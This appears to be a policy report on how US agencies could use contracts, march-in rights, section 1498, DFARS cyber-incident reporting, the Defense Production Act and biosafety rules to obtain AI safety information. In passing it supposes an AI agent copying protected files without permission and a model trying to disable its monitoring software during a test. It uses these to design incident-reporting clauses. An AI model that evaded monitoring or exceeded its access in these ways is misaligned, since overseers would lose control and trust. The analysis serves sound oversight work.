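None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases systematically. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that screened veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because its improvements did not justify the extra cost. Officials did not document the lessons, even though the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect such lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a government-wide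 repository, and the agencies agreed.

### What state contracts contain

States buy AI under their own procurement laws, and their contracts give some idea of how often buyers ask for safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed the provisions of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classified 77% of them as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

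The transparency figure may be less bleak than it looks, because it is a share of provisions, not of contracts. If every contract had 20 provisions and one dealt with transparency, the share would be only 5%. The share could be similar if a few contracts had many such provisions and most had none, so the percentage does not show how many contracts cover transparency. The figure for fairness and accountability has the same limitation.

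Counting clauses also gives a short promise of transparency the same weight as a detailed right to examine training records. Some boilerplate, such as a general right to audit the vendor, may also be useful for safety. A clause is worth little if nobody enforces it, and a researcher cannot tell from the contract whether anyone does.

Weak terms can last a decade or more, because some state contracts run that long. Both weak and good terms can spread, because states and local governments often adopt a contract that another state has negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists recommends standard clauses for responsible AI, closer review of riskier purchases, and fact sheets that vendors would have to provide before a state awarded or renewed a contract.

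### Bargaining before and after the award

The Stryker programme shows the value of seeking data rights during a competition. The Army has repeatedly tried and failed to get unlimited data rights for the base vehicle. When it held a competition to fit a new medium-calibre weapon system to the Stryker, it gave better ratings to bidders that offered broader data rights. According to GAO, it got a full set of technical data for the weapon system and its connection to the vehicle. The Army could likewise favour AI developers that offer outside testing or prompt incident reports.

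An agency that lacks data rights can sometimes obtain them later if the company still wants something from it. The Navy bought a full technical data package for the F/A-18 along with its last production order. The Navy and the manufacturer divided the data into three groups. The government may share the first group freely. It must offer the manufacturer certain work before it can give the second group to another company. The third group consists of 20 system specifications that only a few officials may view when they need to.

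A similar compromise might work for AI. A developer could let the agency share ordinary test results widely, send more sensitive records to an approved laboratory, and show details of its safeguards only to a few named officials. But Pentagon officials generally agreed that a programme has few good options once production has ended.

Dependence on one supplier also makes it harder for an agency to set performance conditions. F-35 officials told GAO that Lockheed had great leverage in negotiations and that the military's readiness requirements were higher than contractors would consider possible. The programme therefore set lower targets for bonus payments. Between 2020 and 2023, it paid Lockheed more than $114 million in bonuses tied to readiness and parts supply, while performance on both generally stagnated or got worse.

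An agency that depends on one AI developer could agree to equally undemanding safety targets. For now, though, agencies can change AI models more easily than fighter aircraft. GSA's USAi platform offers models from several companies, and Maven gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. Switching will become harder once agencies have fine-tuned a model on their own data and built their daily work around it, so they should negotiate testing and reporting terms before then.

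## March-in and similar powers: how often they were used and why

An agency that signed a contract or grant without good terms may still have powers under federal law. For publicly funded research, the best known are march-in rights, which let an agency require the owner of a patented invention it funded to license it to someone else. Congress created these rights in 1980, and no agency has ever exercised them. Agencies have used some related powers far more often, including the right to use a patented invention without permission and pay for it later.

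### What the Bayh-Dole Act allows

Before 1980, the government generally kept the rights to inventions its contractors made. Congress came to believe that companies would not spend money turning early research into products if competitors could immediately copy the results. The Bayh-Dole Act therefore lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In 1983, President Reagan told agencies to treat larger contractors the same way.

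In return, the government keeps a free licence to use the invention, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. The agency that funded the work can also march in, but only on one of four grounds in 35 U.S.C. 203. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016) sets them out. The agency must find that action is necessary because:

1. the owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention, and is not likely to do so within a reasonable time;
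2. there are health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy;
3. federal regulations specify requirements for public use that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy; or
4. the owner did not get a required promise of manufacture in the United States, or an exclusive licensee broke that promise.

Practical application means putting the invention to use and making its benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Most arguments about march-in are over whether an invention sold at a very high price meets that definition.

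If one of the grounds applies, the agency can order the owner to license the patent to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. The owner keeps the patent and would presumably receive royalties from the new licensee.

### A poor fit for AI models

March-in applies only to patented inventions, which limits the use of its health-or-safety ground for AI oversight. AI companies usually protect a model's weights, training data and test records by keeping them secret. A patent licence would let another company use a method without being sued, but it would not oblige the developer to give anyone a copy of the model. GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) adds that other transaction agreements may fall outside the Act, so the Pentagon might have no march-in rights even over patented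 inventions from its 2025 agreements with AI companies.

Licensing a second producer is also the wrong remedy for a dangerous product. Suppose a university patents a training method developed with NSF money, and a company with an exclusive licence uses it to build a model that gives detailed help with biological weapons. NSF could march in and let a second company use the method, but it could not inspect the first company's model or stop its sale. The second company might soon build a dangerous model too.

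March-in makes more sense when one company controls a safety technique that others need. If the university had patented a way to detect tampering with a model's weights, and its only licensee refused to share it, NSF could argue that the refusal left a safety need unmet. The third ground might apply if a federal regulation required developers to use the technique. There may be suitable inventions, since GAO counted 129,643 patents filed from 2000 to 2024 that disclosed federal support, 13,720 of them involving computer technology. But a patent applicant has to publish how the invention works, and some companies prefer not to patent their most important innovations.

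An agency does not need to march in if it only wants its own testers to use an invention it funded, because its free licence already covers work on the government's behalf. But that licence "does not provide rights or access to a licensee's final product", as Harold Varmus, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote in 1999. His letter appears in *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*, a case list by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for cheaper medicines.

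A company that sells to the government also cannot assume that the government's licence protects it. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna cited Northwestern University's licence to the government, its customer, but failed to escape the university's patent suit over Covid vaccines. An outside laboratory planning to use a patented technique in government tests should ask the agency for written authorisation.

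### The petitions

Agencies can start march-in proceedings themselves, but the record consists mostly of petitions from outsiders. *Do March-In Rights Ensure Access to Medical Products* (Treasure, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2015) found five petitions that NIH had fully reviewed. The Congressional Research Service counted six in August 2016, after NIH had refused another, and believed that no agency other than NIH had received any.

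GAO's 2026 figure of "about a dozen" petitions is the best available because it includes those sent to the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the Federal Trade Commission. It cannot be exact, because nobody keeps an official list. GAO relied partly on records kept by KEI, which filed some of the petitions itself. The eleven cases below come from GAO and KEI.

| Year | Product and agency | Complaint | Result and reason |
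|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | CellPro's bone marrow device (NIH) | CellPro had lost a patent case and wanted a licence | Refused: the patent's owner and its licensees were making reasonable efforts to sell their own product |
| 1999 | Ventana, genetic tests (Energy) | Another company had an exclusive licence | Settled: Ventana got a licence |
| 2002 | Berkeley HeartLab, cholesterol testing method (Energy) | A conflict of interest had affected the choice of licensee | No march-in; KEI lists no formal decision |
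| 2004 | Norvir, HIV drug (NIH) | The maker had raised the price by 400% | Refused: the drug was sufficiently available, and drug prices were a matter for Congress |
| 2004 | Xalatan, glaucoma drug (NIH) | The price was two to five times that in other rich countries | Refused: the drug was on sale and in use |
| 2010 | Fabrazyme, for Fabry disease (NIH) | The maker was rationing the drug | Refused: the maker was fixing the problem, and no rival could get approval sooner |
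| 2012 | Norvir again (NIH) | The price was higher than in other rich countries | Refused: price differences did not meet any of the four grounds |
| 2016 | Xtandi, prostate cancer drug (NIH and Defense) | The list price was about $129,000 a year | Refused: sales were rising and there was no sign of a shortage |
| 2017 | Zinbryta, for multiple sclerosis (health department) | Petitioners wanted the government to use its rights in the patents | No march-in; the drug later left the market over safety problems |
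| 2019 | Xtandi (Army) | The price was unreasonable | Declined |
| 2021 | Xtandi (health department) | The price was unreasonable | Refused in 2023: the drug was widely available, and march-in would take too long to lower the price |

The total depends a little on what counts as a petition, because some of these requests also asked the government to use its free licence, and the petitioners in the 2016 Xtandi case appealed the following year. But no agency marched in, however the petitions are counted.

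CellPro probably had the strongest early case for march-in. NIH accepted that CellPro had the only device of its kind approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but refused to march in. One reason was that Johns Hopkins University, which owned the patents, and its licensees had not tried to take the device off the market immediately. KEI says the refusal led to CellPro's bankruptcy and the loss of a device that some cancer doctors preferred.

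The Fabrazyme petition was the closest to a safety emergency. The drug was the only approved treatment for a rare inherited disease, and KEI says that several American patients became ill during a shortage and that one died. NIH thought a patent licence would not help, because another manufacturer would probably not get FDA approval before the maker, Genzyme, fixed its factory. An AI company that received an emergency licence to a patented training method would face a similar delay, since it would still have to train and test its own model.

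### The attempt to make price a ground

In December 2023 NIST, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the Bayh-Dole regulations, published draft guidance on when agencies should march in. Under the draft, agencies could consider a product's price under two of the grounds, practical application and health or safety. On health or safety, an agency might ask whether a company had used a disaster to impose a sudden, steep price increase. The draft did not define an unreasonable price. Although drugs dominated the public debate, none of the draft's three drug examples discussed price as a reason to march in.

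The guidance would not have bound agencies, but it reversed the direction of an earlier proposal. In January 2021 NIST proposed a rule that would have prevented agencies from marching in because of price alone, but it dropped that provision from the final rule in 2023. GAO points out that the guidance and the dropped provision are compatible, since price can be one factor without being sufficient.

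NIST received 51,762 comments that took a side, and about 91% supported the draft, but GAO found that 98% of the comments copied one of nine templates. Of the 1,022 that people had written themselves, 656 supported the draft and 366 opposed it. All 52 universities that commented were opposed. Their most common worry was that companies would stop licensing inventions if the government might later intervene over the price.

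Some officials at agencies that had helped write the draft also disagreed with including price. NIST told GAO that there was not enough consensus and that the new administration had different priorities. As of December 2025, NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance. The American Institute of Physics reported that the Trump administration had not withdrawn it.

Supporters of march-in think the government should keep the option of using it over price. Corrigan and Venkatram, in *Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights*, argue that ruling this out would give companies "near-total control" over the terms on which the public benefits from inventions it helped pay for. IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO* (2026) replies that the law does not authorise march-in over price, and that rivals would exploit the threat of march-in against small companies,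 which license 70% of Bayh-Dole inventions.

### The action against Harvard

On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University that his department was reviewing all of its federally funded research and beginning the march-in process. The law firm WSGR lists three alleged breaches: failing to disclose inventions on time, to ensure manufacture in the United States, and to put inventions to practical use. The department gave Harvard until 5 September to supply a list of its federally funded patents and evidence that it had complied with the Act.

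The letter combined two powers. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, the department planned to use section 203 to license Harvard's patents to others and section 202 to take ownership of inventions Harvard had failed to disclose on time. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Threatens to Take Over Harvard’s Patents* (2025) that she had never seen the government try to reclaim a university's patents.

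The letter's legal basis looked weak. An agency must first tell the patent owner in writing that it is considering march-in and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, its formal notice must state the supporting facts and the field of use the licence would cover. Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* says that Lutnick did not follow this procedure, and points out that the letter accused Harvard of breaking the rules while asking for the information that would show whether it had. In addition, march-in authority belongs to the agency that funded the invention, so the Commerce Department could not normally march in on Harvard's inventions from NIH grants.

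The letter came during a much larger dispute, in which the administration had frozen Harvard's federal funding in April and the university was suing over the freeze. Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the political motivation seemed clear but the legal theory did not. Justin Mendoza, whose group wants the government to use march-in rights to lower drug prices, thought the letter looked like an abuse of the Act because it did not identify any product that was overpriced or in short supply.

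Harvard rejected the allegations. The department has not announced any licence or transfer of title, and GAO wrote in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. Lutnick has since made a broader proposal, telling an interviewer that the government should receive half of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research. In October 2026, Allen's *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* called proposals to manage federal research like a government venture fund "a profoundly bad idea".

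The Harvard letter could give AI developers a reason to limit what they let officials see, because it suggests that officials may use an old research grant against its recipient in an unrelated dispute. An agency that wants access for safety testing would do well to state in the contract what it may use that access for.

### Why no agency has marched in

The four grounds explain most of the refusals. Most petitioners wanted cheaper drugs, but Congress did not mention price in any of the grounds. NIH has consistently held that a drug has reached practical application if patients can get it, whatever it costs. No court has ruled on this reading, because no agency has marched in and so no owner has had a march-in decision to appeal.

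Even on a generous reading of the law, march-in would often achieve little, because one product can depend on several patents and the agency can license only those that came from its funding. *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices* (Ouellette and Sampat, 2024) examined 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. It found that 8% had at least one federally funded patent, but only 18 drugs (2%), including Xtandi, had unexpired patents that all came from federal funding. An advanced AI model probably depends even less on publicly funded patents, since it also relies on private data, computing power and unpublished methods.

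Slow procedures are part of the explanation, but a smaller part than people often suggest. If an agency marches in on the first or third ground, it cannot enforce its decision until the owner has exhausted all appeals, which could go as far as the Supreme Court. The Act does not impose this delay when the ground is health or safety, or domestic manufacturing. But the earlier stages can also be slow. The Energy Department spent 30 months establishing the facts in the Ventana case, and the health department cited the length of the proceedings when it refused the last Xtandi petition.

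Agencies also fear driving away the companies they want to work with. In the CellPro case, NIH said that forced licensing for one company's benefit could make others less willing to invest in federally funded medical technology. Nobody can test this prediction directly, because no agency has ever marched in.

From 1989 to 1995, NIH put a clause in research agreements with companies, and in exclusive licences to its own inventions, that called for a reasonable relationship between a product's price and the public investment in it. NIH removed the clause because it believed it was deterring companies. The number of research agreements then rose sharply, and NIH thought the removal was the most likely cause.

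NIH's experience with its pricing clause is evidence that a pricing condition can deter companies, but the effect may have been smaller than it looked. In 1996, NIH introduced a simpler agreement for companies that only supplied research materials, and these agreements inflated the later totals of agreements. Every company that wanted to work with NIH also had to accept the pricing clause at the start, whereas march-in is a remote possibility that might affect a successful product many years later. A duty to report security failures would threaten a company's profits much less than a vague limit on its prices, so NIH's experience does not show that AI developers would reject agreements with safety conditions.

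Agency culture probably matters too, though it is harder to measure. Research agencies rely on good relations with the universities and companies they would have to confront. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials may want jobs in industry later, and that some may be named as inventors on the patents in question. It suggests that Congress could give the decision to a different body. A body with no research programme to protect might decide a case like Fabrazyme differently, but it would have to apply the same four grounds for march-in.

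Treasure and colleagues studied the Act's legislative history and the hearings on past petitions, and interviewed 12 experts on march-in rights. Some of the experts thought NIH's caution in refusing petitions showed the system was working as intended, while others thought it showed the law needed reform. The first view is easier to defend if the Act was meant only to get inventions onto the market, and the second makes more sense if it was also meant to give taxpayers some control over them.

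### What threats achieved

March-in rights have had some effect without any agency exercising them. KEI describes several cases in which a petition or threat seems to have changed what an owner did:

- The health department used its march-in authority as leverage in 2001 to get an open licence on stem cell patents held by a foundation at the University of Wisconsin.
- Abbott, which made Norvir, reversed its 400% price increase for federal programmes after the 2004 petition. These programmes covered roughly 70% of patients receiving HIV drugs.
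- In 2006 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention threatened to license patents needed to make vaccines against avian flu.
- After refusing the Fabrazyme petition, NIH put pressure on the medical school that owned the patent, which stopped trying to block the sale of a competing drug in Europe.

KEI has an interest in showing that petitions work, and the companies may have had other reasons to give way. Still, KEI's account is broadly consistent with other evidence. People GAO interviewed said march-in authority gives agencies useful leverage to get inventions onto the market. Treasure and colleagues concluded that the authority can win "minor concessions" and may lead universities to choose licensees that are more likely to commercialise an invention.

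In the stem cell and flu cases, officials wanted other people to be able to use particular patents, and march-in could have made that possible. A threat to march in would be much weaker against an AI developer that refused to share its test results, because its lawyers would know that the agency could not get the results that way.

### Using a patent and paying later

Another law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, is much more useful to the government. If an agency uses a patented invention without permission, the owner can claim money but cannot stop the use. The law applies the same rule to copyright, as in the Bitmanagement and 4DD cases. Contractors are also protected if the government authorises or consents to their use, and a standard contract clause often gives that consent in advance. The law covers all patents, whoever funded the research, and the agency does not have to prove any of the four march-in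 grounds.

Section 1498 comes up regularly in defence, although people sometimes say that the government has never used it. In *FastShip v. United States* (2018), for example, the Federal Circuit approved about $7.1 million in damages because the Navy had used a patented hull and propulsion design in a Littoral Combat Ship. The military also bought cheaper copies of patented medicines, such as the antibiotic tetracycline, from foreign manufacturers around 1960.

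Since the 1970s the government has rarely used section 1498 to get cheaper medicines, but the threat of using it can still help lower prices. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary suggested that the government might buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by about half. This threat was more credible than one based on march-in, because the government could have bought the generics first and argued with Bayer over payment later.

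The government has often used section 1498 but has never used march-in, because the two powers differ in purpose and procedure. Agencies usually use section 1498 to get something they need themselves, such as a ship, and they can act before anyone has settled the legal questions. March-in requires a formal finding against a research partner, usually for the benefit of another company or the public.

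Section 1498 could remove patents as an obstacle to AI testing. If a developer had patented a method for testing models, the government could authorise a laboratory to use it, and the developer could then claim payment. The laboratory would still need another way to get the model itself.

### Losing a patent for failing to report it

The government has sometimes taken ownership of a funded invention because the contractor did not report it. The main case is *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004). Campbell Plastics, a small company, had an Army contract to develop parts for an aircrew gas mask. The contract required it to disclose each invention promptly and list its inventions on a standard form.

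The company developed a way to make the mask with sonic welding but did not report it as an invention on the forms. It later patented the method, and the Army demanded ownership. The company argued that its progress reports and drawings had already shown the Army how the mask worked. The Federal Circuit upheld the Army's decision because scattered technical details were not the clear disclosure the contract required.

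Until 2018, the standard terms gave an agency 60 days to demand title after it learned that a recipient had missed a deadline. NIST then removed that limit, but recipients still keep most of their inventions. GAO's *Funding Recipients Keep Most Federally Funded Inventions, but Some Cited Reporting Challenges* (2026) found that recipients chose to give up about 21% of the inventions they reported in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

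The contract term in Campbell Plastics is a better model for AI incident reporting than march-in. It simply required the contractor to submit a form by a deadline, and the Army did not have to prove any harm to the public. An agency could write a similar term into an AI contract. For example, the agency's data rights might stay narrow as long as the developer reported serious failures within three days, but the developer would have to grant it a wider licence if it concealed one.

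The agency would have to discover the concealment, as the Army did when the patent appeared. A wider licence would be a serious penalty only if the agency had a copy of the model or could demand one. Developers with many other customers would probably refuse to risk their main asset over a late report, so a financial penalty might be easier to negotiate.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act came closer than any other power to securing safety information about frontier AI, and it applies regardless of who paid for the models. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president direct industry towards defence needs. Agencies use it routinely. The Defense Department, for example, places roughly 300,000 orders a year that suppliers must put ahead of other work. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's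 industrial capacity, and wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

President Biden used this information power in an executive order on AI in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very large models. It initially covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to report:

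- their training activities and plans;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

These duties applied even if a company kept the model on its own servers or sold it on commercial terms, and the government did not need a copy of the weights. Companies had to share the results of relevant safety tests, but an agency might want more than that. The order did not let the government test the models itself, and it did not create a general duty to report dangerous incidents after release.

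The department began collecting information in early 2024 through a pilot survey. That September it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that had crossed the thresholds or planned to do so within six months. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure production in emergencies, not to regulate a new technology. The government replied that it needed to know whether the models that national defence might depend on were safe and reliable, and no court settled the dispute.

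President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department never finalized the proposed rule. The Act remained available, and in 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use the company's models.

This history gives some support to putting safety duties in contracts. A new president can end, in a day and without negotiating with the companies, a reporting requirement that rests on an executive order. A duty in a signed contract continues until it expires or the government agrees to change it, so it is harder to abandon by accident, although an agency that no longer wants the reports can stop enforcing the clause.

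## Reporting, inspection and safety duties that agencies do enforce

A defence contractor that discovers a break-in on certain computer systems must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours. A university that takes federal health money for genetic engineering research must follow federal safety rules in all its research of that kind, including projects funded by private donors. Agencies wrote both duties into their awards as terms that don't depend on data rights, and similar terms could cover much of what a licence to an AI model leaves out.

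### The 72-hour cyber report

The defence duty comes from DFARS clause 252.204-7012, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It protects *covered defence information*: unclassified but sensitive material, such as source code with a military use, that the department supplies or the contractor creates or uses for the contract. A *cyber incident* is an action through a computer network that compromises a system or its information, or could harm either. The contractor has to report one if it affects the protected information, a system that holds it, or work that the contract designates as critical to military operations. It must then:

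- search its network for evidence of what the intruder reached;
- file a report within 72 hours of discovery;
- send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center;
- keep complete copies of the affected systems, and the relevant network monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report;
- give the department access, on request, to anything else it needs for a forensic analysis.

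The clause also lets the department use the report itself for any lawful government purpose. The department can share the contractor's other information with investigators, people helping to fix the problem and organisations that the incident may affect, but it must guard against unauthorised use or release. These terms apply regardless of who paid to develop the stolen software.

Contractors must put the clause into subcontracts that involve protected information, even for commercial products. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and gives the main contractor only its number. That should reassure suppliers like the F-35 subcontractor that feared Lockheed would get its data.

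If the Navy's contract with Tern, the invented AI company, had included this clause, Tern would have to report the theft of its base weights from any system that also held protected Navy records. It would probably have no such duty if the thieves took them from a separate system. Bad advice to a ship's crew would not count as a cyber incident. But the definition does not require a human intruder, so an AI agent that copied protected files without permission would arguably trigger a report.

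The Department of Defense's *Subpart 204.73* bars officials from treating a report, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate, so companies have less reason to keep quiet. It also excludes the reporting clause from contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so a company that sells an agency an unmodified AI program may have no duty to report under that clause.

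### What contractors leave out

GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity*, published in November 2022, estimated how well contractors had complied. They filed more than 1,500 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021. About 51% arrived more than four days after discovery, and 20% arrived more than 20 days after. Many also lacked basic information:

| Information the report should give | Estimated share without a clear answer |
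|---|---|
| Whether the attack succeeded | 55% |
| Whether it affected protected information | 21% |
| Which defence programmes or systems it involved | 20% |
| Contract details or a government contact | 13% |

Some of these gaps are understandable, because company representatives told GAO that they had little information after three days, though they considered that deadline reasonable for a first report. The bigger problem is that only 11% of the reports included a follow-up. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center said that following up with companies took a lot of staff time and that some did not reply. The center also had no authority to enforce the deadline, because that is the job of each contract's contracting officer.

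Companies also disagreed about what they had to report and when. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in widely used network software. Several contractors found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or take any data. Others started counting the 72 hours only after an internal review confirmed an incident, which could delay the report by several weeks.

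An AI clause would run into the same problem. If a model tried to switch off its monitoring software during a test, the developer could say that nothing happened because the attempt failed. The clause should therefore list the reportable events, set the deadline from the first reasonable suspicion and require a second report once the company knows more. Contractors may be more willing to cooperate than the late reports suggest, since they also submitted 4,371 voluntary reports over the same period about activity that the existing clause did not cover.

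### Inspection and audit

Agencies also have standard rights to check a contractor's work themselves. In the codified FAR, the usual clause for fixed-price goods lets the government inspect and test them wherever practicable, including during manufacture. The contractor must provide reasonable facilities and help at no extra charge, and the government can reject goods that do not meet the contract. A separate audit clause lets the government examine certain contractors' cost and pricing records, usually until three years after final payment. Auditors use it mainly to check what the government paid, so it would rarely lead them to a model's safety tests.

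The government has weaker rights in commercial purchases. It may test a product or service once the vendor submits it for acceptance. Before then, it normally relies on the vendor's own quality controls, unless customers in that market usually inspect earlier. GAO can examine records directly related to many of the larger commercial contracts, but vendors do not have to create records they would not otherwise keep.

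An agency could therefore test a commercial AI service before accepting it, and reject the service if it failed a requirement in the contract. These clauses would not let the agency observe the model's training or demand the developer's internal test results. It is unclear whether the agency could repeat its acceptance tests each time the vendor updated the model, so the contract should allow this explicitly.

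Defence cybersecurity has a stricter system. A contractor that handles protected information needs a security assessment no more than three years old before it can win a contract. In the basic version, the company scores itself and the contracting officer checks that the score is in the department's database. Government staff carry out the most thorough version. (*DFARS 7012*, a guide from the compliance firm Summit 7, lists the assessment clause, formerly 252.204-7020, as 252.240-7997.) A separate defence agency oversees how companies protect classified information. GAO reported in April 2026 that this agency had reviewed thousands of incidents in 2023 that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry.

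### How cybersecurity certification became a contract requirement

A company can post a score that is much too high, and for years the department had no routine way to find out. The system it now uses goes back to a 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information, as Tillipman recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). The cyber clause later gave defence contractors until the end of 2017 to meet a set of 110 security requirements. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not doing so consistently. Congress then told the department to create a common framework, and in 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the three levels in the current version:

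| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about the contract | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Defense Department staff, every three years |

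Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. They must hold the level named in the solicitation by the time of award.

Industry objected to the original framework's complexity, its number of requirements and above all the cost of outside assessments. Small businesses make up about three quarters of the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the department. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version, with estimated assessment costs from $4,042 to $117,768. The contract clause took effect on 10 November 2025, and the department is phasing it in over 36 months. If the department keeps to that schedule, it will finish almost 11 years after the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements.

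Contractors already had to meet most of these requirements, so certification mainly adds the cost of proving that they do. That cost can be serious for a machine shop with one small defence contract. A leading AI developer would hardly notice it, but a university team or a start-up might well object.

A shortage of assessors may be harder to fix. GAO found that the department had not documented what it would do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials said that leaders could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. The department agreed to plan for the problem. People who can assess a frontier AI model are probably even scarcer. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the cybersecurity experience and recommends using risk categories to decide which AI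 systems need an audit. It would let outside auditors help but leave the final approval to the government.

A certificate also needs a stable standard. The cyber clause originally held each contractor to the version of the security requirements in force when the agency asked for bids. The department has since fixed the standard at Revision 2 of those requirements, according to *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a notice from ND-ISAC, the defence industry's information-sharing centre. AI tests go out of date faster than security controls, so an AI clause with a fixed test could soon be useless. If the clause followed the latest test instead, companies would be unsure what they had promised.

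### What a false assurance can cost

Contractors that falsely claim to meet a security standard can be sued under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or makes a false statement material to one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private people, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. That share gives insiders a reason to reveal problems that an agency would struggle to find by itself.

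The Justice Department announced several cybersecurity settlements in 2025, including these:

| Company or institution | Payment | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses while claiming to meet security standards |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Did defence work on an internal system that did not meet the security rules |
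| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Did not meet security requirements and left an inflated score uncorrected |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Failed to meet security requirements at a research laboratory and submitted a false score |

MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant it hired then put the true score at minus 142, but the company did not correct the figure for almost a year, and by then it had received a government subpoena. The Illumina case is probably the closest to AI because it concerned the security of a product, and the government argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. These cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

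The Act works best when the company has promised something definite, because it would be hard to prove that a developer had falsely promised "responsible" AI. A false certification that it ran a named test before each release would be much easier to prove.

The agency's conduct also has to show that the promise matters to its decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement does not become material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. If officials know that a company is breaking a rule and keep paying in full, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. An agency that paid a developer in full for two years, knowing that its incident reports were late, could therefore have trouble suing over late reports in the third year.

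### Biosafety rules that cover a whole institution

Nearly 50 years ago, NIH introduced guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of genetic material. The guidelines now also cover synthetic genetic material. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must follow the guidelines in all such projects, whoever pays for them. A germ that escapes from a privately funded laboratory is just as dangerous to people nearby, and Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview* explains that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it.

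A local biosafety committee reviews recombinant DNA experiments. If the institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its awards for this research, or require prior NIH approval for any or all of its recombinant DNA projects. Institutions have 30 days to report significant problems, violations and accidents, but must immediately report some exposures, including potential exposures at the two highest containment levels.

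NIH plans to replace the guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general, including natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would widen oversight while removing red tape for low-risk research. According to NIH's table of the changes (2026), institutions would have to use a standard incident form and post all their incident reports on a public website, but would no longer have to report minor incidents to NIH. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, *Immediate*, still showed the draft as under consideration in mid-November.

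On 20 July 2026, the government issued much stricter rules for the most dangerous research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society. Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet this definition. An independent body reviews the borderline cases and may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

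If a funded project unexpectedly appears to cross the policy's threshold, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The policy directs agencies to include these terms in every life-sciences contract, grant, cooperative agreement and other transaction. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to payment. This is meant to make False Claims Act cases easier, although *Escobar* limits the effect of that wording.

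Institutions that take federal life-sciences money must also tell their main funding agency every year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that the government does not fund. The government can only encourage institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

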